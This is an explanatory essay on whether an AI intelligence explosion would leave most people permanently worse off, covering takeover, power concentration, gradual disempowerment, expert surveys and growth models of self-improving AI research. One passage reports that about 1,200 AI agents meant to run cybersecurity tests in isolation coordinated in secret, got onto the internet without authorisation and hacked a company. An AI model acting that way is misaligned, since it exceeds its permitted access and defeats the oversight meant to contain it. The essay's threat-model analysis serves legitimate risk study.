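# Would an intelligence explosion leave most people worse off?

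## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would count as most people losing?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that it would compress years of advances into months or less. Their group includes university scientists and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate this research. They consider an explosion possible but call the evidence preliminary.

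*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) credits the idea to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind.

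Some people argue that an intelligence explosion would be a disaster for most of humanity. The dispute is partly over facts about AI, many of them still unknown, and partly over what "worse off" means, because two people can agree on every detail of a future and still disagree about whether most people lost in it.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It is a neural network, a huge collection of numbers called weights that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, describes how developers train these models rather than writing the weights by hand. They first collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, they run the model over billions or trillions of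 examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. The reward may depend on what people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. Finally, they add software around the model, such as web access or tools for long tasks, and start using the system, often inside the company first.

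Compute means chips and the calculations they perform. Most research compute goes into work that the public never sees. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training of the models it released. They put the share for final training at 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data and models that were never released. Final training also took a small share of the compute for Moshi, a speech model well short of the frontier. It used less than 4% of the project's total, according to *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), and the team discarded 42% of its training runs because of bad settings, mistakes or bugs.

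AI research involves a lot of trial and error on expensive computers. A researcher has an idea, writes the code, tests it at a small scale and uses the result to decide whether to run a bigger test. Frontier companies employ thousands of people to do this. The number of computers is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before. An intelligence explosion becomes conceivable once AI systems can also do the researchers' part of the work.

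### From steady progress to an explosion

AI has advanced very fast for a decade without exploding. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, break the growth into three factors. Each year a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computation, companies have spent about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 11 times a year in "effective compute", meaning computation adjusted for how well the software uses it. Genewein and colleagues round this down to 10, and say the true figure could be higher. Such growth is steady in a precise sense, since the yearly multiple stays roughly the same. In an explosion the multiple itself would rise. (Effective compute is an input. How much more capable AI becomes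 with each tenfold increase is a separate question, which they leave open.)

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that in turn build better ones, might raise the multiple. Ord uses the term broadly, including cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon end. By that definition, the process has begun. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures showing that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising only at a high level, and by August it did 26% that way.

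Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests watching for companies to shift compute away from serving customers and towards running their own coding and research agents. At ten times the present speed, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. Whether the loop speeds up like that or dies away depends partly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

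Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. It is fast if it takes weeks or months and gradual if it takes years or decades. Superintelligence, at the far end of this passage, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, requiring it to outperform large human organisations. A gradual takeoff could also reach superintelligence. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, it would be ten billion times larger after a decade, so the world might change radically even without an explosion.

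Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, disputes a common view that the outcome will be all or nothing and will depend only on alignment. One reason to agree with Forethought is that an AI system can be aligned with an owner who wants something very bad for everybody else.

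### What a loss condition is

The phrase "loss condition" comes from games. *A Meditation on Loss Within Games* (Tokarski, 2017) describes a player who meets a loss condition, such as a health score of zero, as entering a state of loss. The player has lost something they valued and can no longer make moves that were open before.

Losing in this sense does not always end the game. Tokarski's example is *The Elder Scrolls III: Morrowind*, a role-playing game in which the player can kill any other character, including those essential to the main story. If the player kills an essential character, a message offers a choice between restoring a saved game and carrying on in a "doomed world". A player who carries on can still explore and fight but can no longer complete the main story.

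Applied to AI, a loss condition is an outcome that leaves most people worse off and that they can no longer reverse. The doomed world illustrates this better than a "game over" screen, because in many of the futures that worry people, most of humanity goes on living, perhaps comfortably. The comparison is imperfect, because people can't restore a saved game as a player can. Also, in Tokarski's definition the player's own moves cause the loss, whereas most people have no part in deciding how companies build AI.

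The definition of losing should include irreversibility because people recover from many losses. A recession or a bad government can leave most of a country worse off for ten years before wages recover or voters remove the government. The same loss is far worse if every later generation has to bear it. Other definitions in the field also include irreversibility. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of existential risk, which covers extinction and other events that "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential for a good future. Most people losing is a lower bar than existential risk, since a civilisation could still achieve impressive things after most of its people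 had lost. Permanence is also the hardest part to establish beforehand, because it requires predicting what people will never manage to undo.

### Five things a person could lose

Most plainly, a person could lose their life. They could also lose political influence, meaning any real say in how society is run, whether through a vote, a strike or a protest. Their absolute living standard, which includes food, housing and health as well as income, could fall. So could their relative share of wealth, which depends on what everyone else has. They could also lose valued work or purpose, the sense that their efforts matter to somebody.

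Bales, a philosopher, draws related distinctions for the case where AI systems themselves seize power. People suffer domination if AI systems hold illegitimate power over them, and incapacitation if they can no longer build a flourishing life, with friendships and meaning as well as food and shelter. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. Bales mostly sets aside whether each of these is bad, and points out that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it. Individuals also differ in how much political influence they have to lose, since many already live under governments they cannot vote out and so have less than people in a democracy such as Denmark.

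Suppose that some years after an intelligence explosion, a woman's income buys three times what it buys today, and a new treatment has cured an illness that would have killed her. AI systems do her old job. The few dozen people who control those systems make every important decision, and nobody can influence them by voting or striking. She has won on survival and absolute living standard but lost on political influence, probably for good. If the world's total income grew thirtyfold while hers tripled, her share of it is a tenth of what it was. Whether losing her job made her worse off depends largely on whether she liked it.

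I know of no agreed way to add these up, but they differ in how easily people could get them back.

Losing political influence matters beyond its direct harm because it can make other losses permanent. People who still have influence can use it to recover other things they have lost, for instance by taxing the owners of AI. Without it, even people with a good income keep that income only as long as somebody else allows it.

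### Worse off than what?

The woman's income triples compared with today. Most people would make that comparison first, but it may overstate the benefit of the explosion because it includes growth that might have happened anyway.

A second comparison is with a slower arrival of the same technology. Chan and colleagues expect an explosion to bring benefits such as medical cures forward by years or decades, though AI would eventually help deliver them at its current pace. They also think an explosion would leave society less time to adapt, weaken human oversight of AI and erode the checks that powerful actors place on one another. Ord worries about the lost time too, and lists speed limits and enforced pauses among the possible restrictions. However, a slower path would also leave some people worse off, such as someone who dies of cancer five years before a cure that an explosion would have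 brought in time.

The third comparison is with never building superintelligence. Medicine and incomes would keep improving without it, but wars and pandemics would still threaten people. Good's paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though he also made its value conditional on people keeping it under control.

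Whether most people lose depends on the comparison, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a typical income is 100 today, and in thirty years would be 150 without superintelligence, 300 if superintelligence arrived slowly, and 200 after an explosion. Most people would then be better off after the explosion than they are today or would have been without superintelligence, but worse off than if it had arrived slowly. The slower arrival is the most informative comparison for a question about the explosion itself rather than advanced AI in general.

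### The average and the majority

An average can rise while most people lose, because a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. For example, a society of 100 people who each start with an income of 100 could face either of two futures in which five of them come to own the AI systems.

| | Income of each of the 95 | Income of each of the 5 | Average income | Share of total going to the 95 |
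|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95% |
| Future A | 80 | 10,000 | 576 | 13% |
| Future B | 150 | 10,000 | 643 | 22% |

In Future A the average rises almost sixfold, but 95 out of 100 people are poorer. In Future B everyone is richer, and the 95 have lost only if losing is judged by relative share.

National figures can mislead in the same way. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so a boom that reached every American could still leave most people in the world where they were, or worse off. Averages also leave out the dead, so average income would go up if a disaster killed the poorest half of humanity.

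Averaging over chances raises a different problem, because an explosion that would probably benefit most people might still be a terrible bet. For example, it might carry a one-in-ten risk of killing everybody and otherwise make everybody better off. An argument that the risk is too high can therefore succeed without showing that most people are likely to lose.

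## What is the argument that most people would lose, and who accepts it?

The argument combines points that different writers have made separately. It has three premises:

1. During an intelligence explosion, AI advances faster than people can notice serious mistakes and correct them.
2. At least one of three things then happens. AI systems with harmful goals take control (AI takeover). Or the systems obey, and the few people who command them gain control that the rest of society can no longer check (power concentration). Or nobody seizes power, but people slowly lose income and influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state (gradual disempowerment).
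3. Nobody can reverse the result.

If all three are true, most people end up permanently worse off, assuming that losing influence makes someone worse off even if their living standard rises. This assumption matters most for gradual disempowerment, because people might live quite comfortably under it.

Speed matters because societies normally recover from mistakes by noticing and correcting them, which takes time. Forethought imagines the past century happening ten times faster. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour deadline would have pushed them into a far riskier course. Forethought concludes that human decision-making would struggle to keep up, but not that faster progress would be worse overall.

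The premise about irreversibility needs defending, since people have undone coups, monopolies and mass unemployment before. Pessimists reply that those recoveries depended on ordinary people being useful. Governments have to bargain with people because they need them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and would lose that reason to bargain if they could replace them with AI.

### From Good's condition to the 2026 version

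Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. This contrast is useful but leaves out an explosion that some humans control at the expense of the rest. Forethought included that case in a 2025 paper, calling it "human takeover". It also argued that people cannot leave every problem for a well-behaved superintelligence to solve later. An agreement to share power, for example, is feasible only if people work on it before the explosion.

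In September 2026, Chan and colleagues described three ways an explosion could raise the risks from advanced AI. In the first, AI's capabilities outgrow society's capacity to steer and adapt. How bad this is depends on whether AI speeds up threats more than defences. Attack and defence in cybersecurity are both largely digital, so they might keep pace with each other. AI could also speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

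People could also lose oversight of the AI systems. As they do less of the research, they lose the opportunity to spot faults and the expertise to fix them, and a misaligned system could corrupt the development of its successors. Chan and colleagues give the example of about 1,200 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face.

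The remaining danger is that checks on power stop working. States, companies and branches of government can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the others. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that prospect could tempt its rivals to strike first. Within a country, a government that had automated its main functions would need the cooperation of fewer people to seize or keep power.

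This list partly overlaps with the argument. Falling behind is the premise about speed, weak oversight leads towards AI takeover, and failing checks lead towards power concentration. Gradual disempowerment appears only in a mention of labour market disruption. Chan and colleagues also conclude only that these risks could rise significantly, whereas the argument concludes that most people will probably lose. They give reasons why the worst may not happen. AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it does so in general, which would give society more time. Experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow new technologies however clever the AI is. AI could also speed up safety research, and if rivals soon obtained the same capabilities, some checks on power would survive.

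### Why several routes make a loss more likely

An optimist has to expect people to avoid all three bad outcomes, while a pessimist needs only one of them to happen. Let *m* be the chance of a permanent loss through AI takeover. Let *c* be the chance of one through power concentration if there is no AI takeover, and *e* the chance of one through gradual disempowerment if people avoid both of the others. The chance of avoiding everything is then (1 − m)(1 − c)(1 − e), so

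P(loss) = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − c)(1 − e).

The numbers in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

| | m | c | e | Chance of avoiding all three | P(loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low risks | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.893 | 10.7% |
| Low risks | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.612 | 38.8% |
| High risks | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 82.5% |

With the low risks, no single outcome has more than a one-in-five chance, but the total is about 39%. Perfect alignment would reduce *m* to zero but lower the total only to 32%. Even that reduction might not happen, because obedient AI would help anyone trying to seize power. If perfect alignment also raised *c* from 0.15 to 0.25, the total would be 40%.

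Any one of the routes is enough for a loss, but they are probably not statistically independent, since haste would make all of them more likely. The formula still works because *c* and *e* are defined as the chances that remain once people have avoided the earlier dangers. It would give the wrong answer with separate estimates for each danger that ignored the others.

The total also includes risk that would exist without an explosion. Gradual disempowerment in particular could happen at today's pace of progress. If a slower arrival of the same technology carried risks of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, its total would be about 32%, and the explosion would add only 7 percentage points.

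### Each route is a chain that can break

A single route tends to look less likely when examined closely, because several things have to go wrong in turn. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, examines AI takeover this way in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where "x-risk" means existential risk. She divides the usual case into three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed; their goals will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe; and there will be enough such systems, with enough ability, to take control of the future from humans. If each step had an even chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be one in eight.

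Grace finds gaps in every step. A system can reliably achieve something without searching for every possible way to achieve it. A household robot could keep the house tidy by following a huge number of "if this, then that" rules, without ever looking for strange new ways to do it. Companies might prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer people who follow rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. As for bad goals, human values already vary, so an AI system's values could miss their target slightly and still fall within the human range.

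Grace argues that human power comes mainly from shared knowledge and cooperation, so an AI system somewhat cleverer than any person might not be able to take control of a whole society. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician. Taking over the world would also be a very inefficient way to achieve most goals.

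In one of her objections, Grace replaces "AI system" with "corporation" throughout the argument. Corporations pursue goals, those goals differ from what is good for humanity, and a large corporation can do things no individual could. By the same reasoning, corporations will destroy the world. They cause serious problems, but few people consider them an existential threat, so anyone making the argument about AI has to explain what makes AI different. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

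Parts of the essay are out of date. In one of Grace's safer futures, demand was mostly for systems like the image generator DALL-E, which transform an input without trying to bring anything about in the world, but AI companies now delegate core research tasks to teams of agents. The point about von Neumann is weaker if there are very many AIs. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. Grace allowed for this, calling the quantity of new cognitive labour an empirical question. The corporation objection has held up better, although the number of AIs may answer it too, since no corporation can copy its best employee a million times.

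Grace also argues that AI systems may struggle to accumulate power because the proceeds of their work will go to their owners. This weakens one part of the pessimistic case and strengthens another, since it is a reason to lower *m* and to raise *c* and *e*.

Power concentration and gradual disempowerment also depend on a series of steps. For power concentration, a group has to get ahead, stay ahead, decide to use its lead against everybody else and overcome their resistance. For gradual disempowerment, AI has to replace most paid work, its owners have to keep most of the gains, and voters have to let this happen while their votes still count. People who picture only the final disaster tend to forget these steps and overestimate its probability. Sceptics can easily make the opposite error, because adding more steps and giving each a moderate chance of failing can make almost any event look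 impossible.

### What researchers say in interviews

AI researchers seem to accept the premise about speed more readily than the rest of the argument. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

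Seventeen interviewees raised adaptation lag, the fear that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it. Only six raised power concentration, and six raised the loss of employment or human relevance. Two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves. More common were doubts about explosive growth for technical reasons such as limited compute, which came up in 16 of the interviews, though a researcher with such doubts can still worry about adaptation lag.

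These were open conversations, so someone who never mentioned power concentration may still worry about it. The sample is also not representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part, and they found ten of those 25 through professional contacts and recommendations. Company researchers took the explosion scenario more seriously than academics did. Some participants attributed this to company researchers seeing rapid progress first-hand. Others pointed out that strong believers tend to leave academia for the companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. Both explanations could be right, so it is hard to know whose opinion should count for more.

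### Surveys and personal estimates

Katja Grace also led one of the largest surveys of the field, in which 2,778 researchers made predictions in October 2023 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One question was about the chance of AI causing human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median of the 1,321 answers as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The question had four versions, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that three had a median of 5% and one had a median of 10%, so the result does not depend on one wording.

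In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for probabilities, which they argue treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. Their mid-2024 survey of 4,260 researchers instead asked what one thing most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 7% for jobs, and 4% each for alignment and control, power concentration, and inequality. Some answers fell under several headings, so at most about 22% named any of the worries behind the pessimistic argument. 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

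The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because the 3% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could easily worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

Neither survey separated a fast path from a slow one. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts, did so in May and June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years:

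| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the catastrophe five times as likely, both by 2050 and by 2100. This comparison comes closer than any other in these surveys to measuring the effect of speed, but AI is also more powerful in the rapid scenario. In 2030, AI is still only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

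Most experts on this panel (57.5%) expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert put American life expectancy in 2100 at 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The same forecasters expected rapid progress to raise growth far more in rich economies than in developing ones, where most people live. An expert can, without contradiction, expect large average gains, a one-in-ten chance of mass death and an unequal division of any gains.

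Some people give much higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His estimate differs from the panel's even more than the percentages do, because it is for extinction rather than the death of a tenth of humanity, and for a decade rather than the rest of the century. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a co-author of Chan and colleagues, told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives no percentage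 but argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

These numbers are evidence that many well-informed people take the danger seriously, including some who build the technology, but not of how large the danger is. A weather forecaster who says "10%" has thousands of past forecasts to check against, while nobody has a record of predicting intelligence explosions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%. Averaging the two estimates would hide that disagreement.

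Answers also depend heavily on who is asked. People who attend an event about existential risk are more worried than most. Before the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience's median answer to a version of the 2023 question fell between 40% and 60%.

Experts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that an OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The panel associates rapid progress with greater danger, so underestimating the pace would lead its members to underestimate the overall risk.

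In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey want to slow or stop frontier development. Researchers can want this without believing that most people will lose.

Most of these estimates concern death or the fate of humanity as a whole, so they are of little use for judging a future in which a few people rule and everyone else survives. Two results are more relevant. If AI progress is rapid, the panel's median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts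 Warn* lists five that stayed above 10% even with cost-effective precautions, including power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that without leaving most of humanity worse off.

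## How could AI that improves AI set off an explosion?

AI could set off an explosion by enlarging the workforce that improves it. Suppose AI systems do all the research at a company with a fixed number of chips, and they find a way to run on half the computation. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers. The larger workforce finds the next improvement sooner, which frees up more computation, and so on. The loop speeds up as long as the workforce grows fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

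This version of the loop needs no new chips. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can start using a better AI system for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

By one estimate, a single company could run millions of AI researchers. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. AI systems generate about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day, so those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower. Even at the current rate of efficiency gains, such a workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

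### The growth model

Economists had a model of technological progress long before anyone applied it to AI. Ord starts from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

Ȧ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

For AI research, the symbols mean the following:

- *A* is the efficiency of AI software. If it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers.
- *Ȧ* ("A-dot") is the rate at which A is increasing.
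- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- *δ* (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- *λ* (lambda) is how much extra researchers help. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they achieve less than that, because they duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way.
- *β* (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. The higher it is, the more labour each further percentage gain requires.

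While humans do the research, L depends on hiring, and percentage growth slows down unless companies keep hiring more people. If AI does all the research, L depends on A instead. It equals the available compute, C, multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it, so L = CA. Substituting this into the equation gives

Ȧ = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, the right-hand side is a constant multiplied by A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β. Increasing A now adds researchers, which speeds up progress by an amount that depends on λ, but it also uses up easy ideas, which slows progress by an amount that depends on β.

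The percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(p−1). If p is below 1, AI keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. If p is exactly 1, the percentage stays the same. If p is above 1, the percentage rises as AI improves.

For example, suppose p is 1.5 and efficiency is tripling each year when AI takes over the research, which is roughly how fast better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of performance. The growth rate is then proportional to the square root of A, so A has to increase a hundredfold for progress to become ten times faster. Progress becomes *m* times faster after (1 − 1/m) / ((p − 1) × g) years, where g is the starting growth rate. Tripling each year makes g the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, so progress becomes ten times faster after 0.9 / (0.5 × 1.1), or about 1.6 years.

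| Pace compared with the start | Efficiency compared with the start | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 10.9 months |
| 5 times | 25 times | 17.5 months |
| 10 times | 100 times | 19.7 months |
| 100 times | 10,000 times | 21.6 months |

At the original pace, a hundredfold gain would have taken more than four years. If p were only 1, efficiency would still be tripling every year and would be nine times its starting level after two years. If p were 0.5, efficiency would be 4.4 times its starting level by then, and the pace of progress would have fallen by more than half.

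When p is 1.5, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 21.8 months. Ord doubts that anybody in the field expects this. The equation might describe part of an explosion well and then fail as AI approached some limit.

Strictly speaking, this is a model of an efficiency explosion, because the number of researchers grows but they don't get smarter. Ord treats it as a rough lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. That could matter a lot if, as Chan and colleagues suggest, even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

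### Estimates of the returns to research effort

Chan and colleagues express the same balance with a different number. Their returns to research effort, *r*, is λ divided by β. Both r and p are above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, so they agree on whether progress accelerates. They can disagree widely about how quickly. If λ is 1.5 and β is 1, then r and p are both 1.5. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, r is still 1.5 but p is only 1.1, and the tenfold pace in the example above would take more than eight years to arrive. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p, which makes the two papers easy to confuse.)

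A simple way to estimate r is to compare how fast a technology improved with how fast its research workforce grew. If efficiency improved at a steady pace and doubled three times while the number of researchers doubled twice, r was 3/2.

The main estimates for AI come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which used historical data on three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues, who define r as λ/β, report the paper's central estimates of r as between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last is entirely above 1, so in two of the three subfields the data are also compatible with a loop that dies away.

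The data have other weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published in each subfield, which leaves out anyone in a neighbouring field whose ideas helped. Existing estimates of r also use training efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to train a system to a given level. How many AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on the efficiency of running them, and nobody knows whether r is similar for that kind of efficiency.

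The estimates are harder to interpret because compute was growing quickly over the same years. Some ideas bring large gains only when there is a lot of compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a lot in large training runs but fairly little in small ones. Estimates that credit all of these gains to researchers are too high for a future in which AI labour multiplies while compute stays roughly fixed. But most estimates also ignore improvements made after pre-training, and that omission would make them too low.

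Averaging over the three subfields, Chan and colleagues get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They assume efficiency doubles every 4.5 months at first, considerably faster than tripling in a year. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half.

The value of λ in this calculation, 1.40, looks high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress 2.6 times, as if researchers helped one another more than they got in one another's way. Ord takes λ to be at most 1. If λ were 1 and r were unchanged, progress would take about 40% longer to reach the tenfold pace, which would still be very fast. But economists have checked equations like these against growth of a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether they hold for a workforce that grows a hundredfold in a year or two.

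### Generation time

In mathematics, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date has a singularity. Ord shows that growth can keep accelerating forever without one. In the equation above, every p higher than 1 leads to a singularity, but this result depends on the equation's form. If each researcher's productivity instead rose in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, the equation would be Ȧ = kA log A, where k is a constant. The growth rate would rise without limit, yet A would be finite on every date. A measure of AI that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would therefore be accelerating, but not necessarily heading for a singularity.

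AI improves in steps, which makes a singularity even harder to reach. A company has to design, train and test a system before that system can help build its successor. The length of this cycle is called the generation time. Ord compares the process to the howl of a microphone placed too close to its speaker. With the speaker 30 metres away, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, often too short for people to notice. The steps in AI can be much longer, because training a frontier model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

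If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount to efficiency, so efficiency stays finite. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, in which AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The faster computers let them think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if successive generations took 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and there would be no singularity however large each improvement was.

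Removing the singularity doesn't slow the explosion much. In the worked case, if the growth rate changes only once every three months, when a new generation of AI takes over the research, the pace passes ten times its starting level after 24 months rather than 20. Ord similarly points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into every year, even though it would have no unusual mathematical properties.

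Ord thinks generation times probably have a floor. If so, progress would accelerate while automation shortened generation times, continue for a while at a very fast but steady rate, and finally level off. Generation time depends on what AI is improving. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, better pre-training takes months, and a new technology for making chips can take decades.

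All this makes it hard to know whether an explosion has begun. Whether growth is heading for a singularity depends on how the loop behaves at levels of AI that nobody has reached, so recent measurements can't settle the question. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, also warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times.

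### How much of the research AI already does

The calculations above start from the point where AI does all the research, which no company has reached. Several measures show how far companies have come, but each has a flaw.

Anthropic's AI model Claude now writes most of the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But a longer program isn't necessarily more useful, and Anthropic thinks the figure almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity.

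Anthropic also rates its research and development tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. This scale is the source of the rise from 1% to 26% in work that AI did with only high-level human supervision. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that no area of the work was fully autonomous by August 2026. The share of work done by AI is hard to convert into a speedup, because the remaining work limits how fast the whole can be finished. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would get done only about 35% faster.

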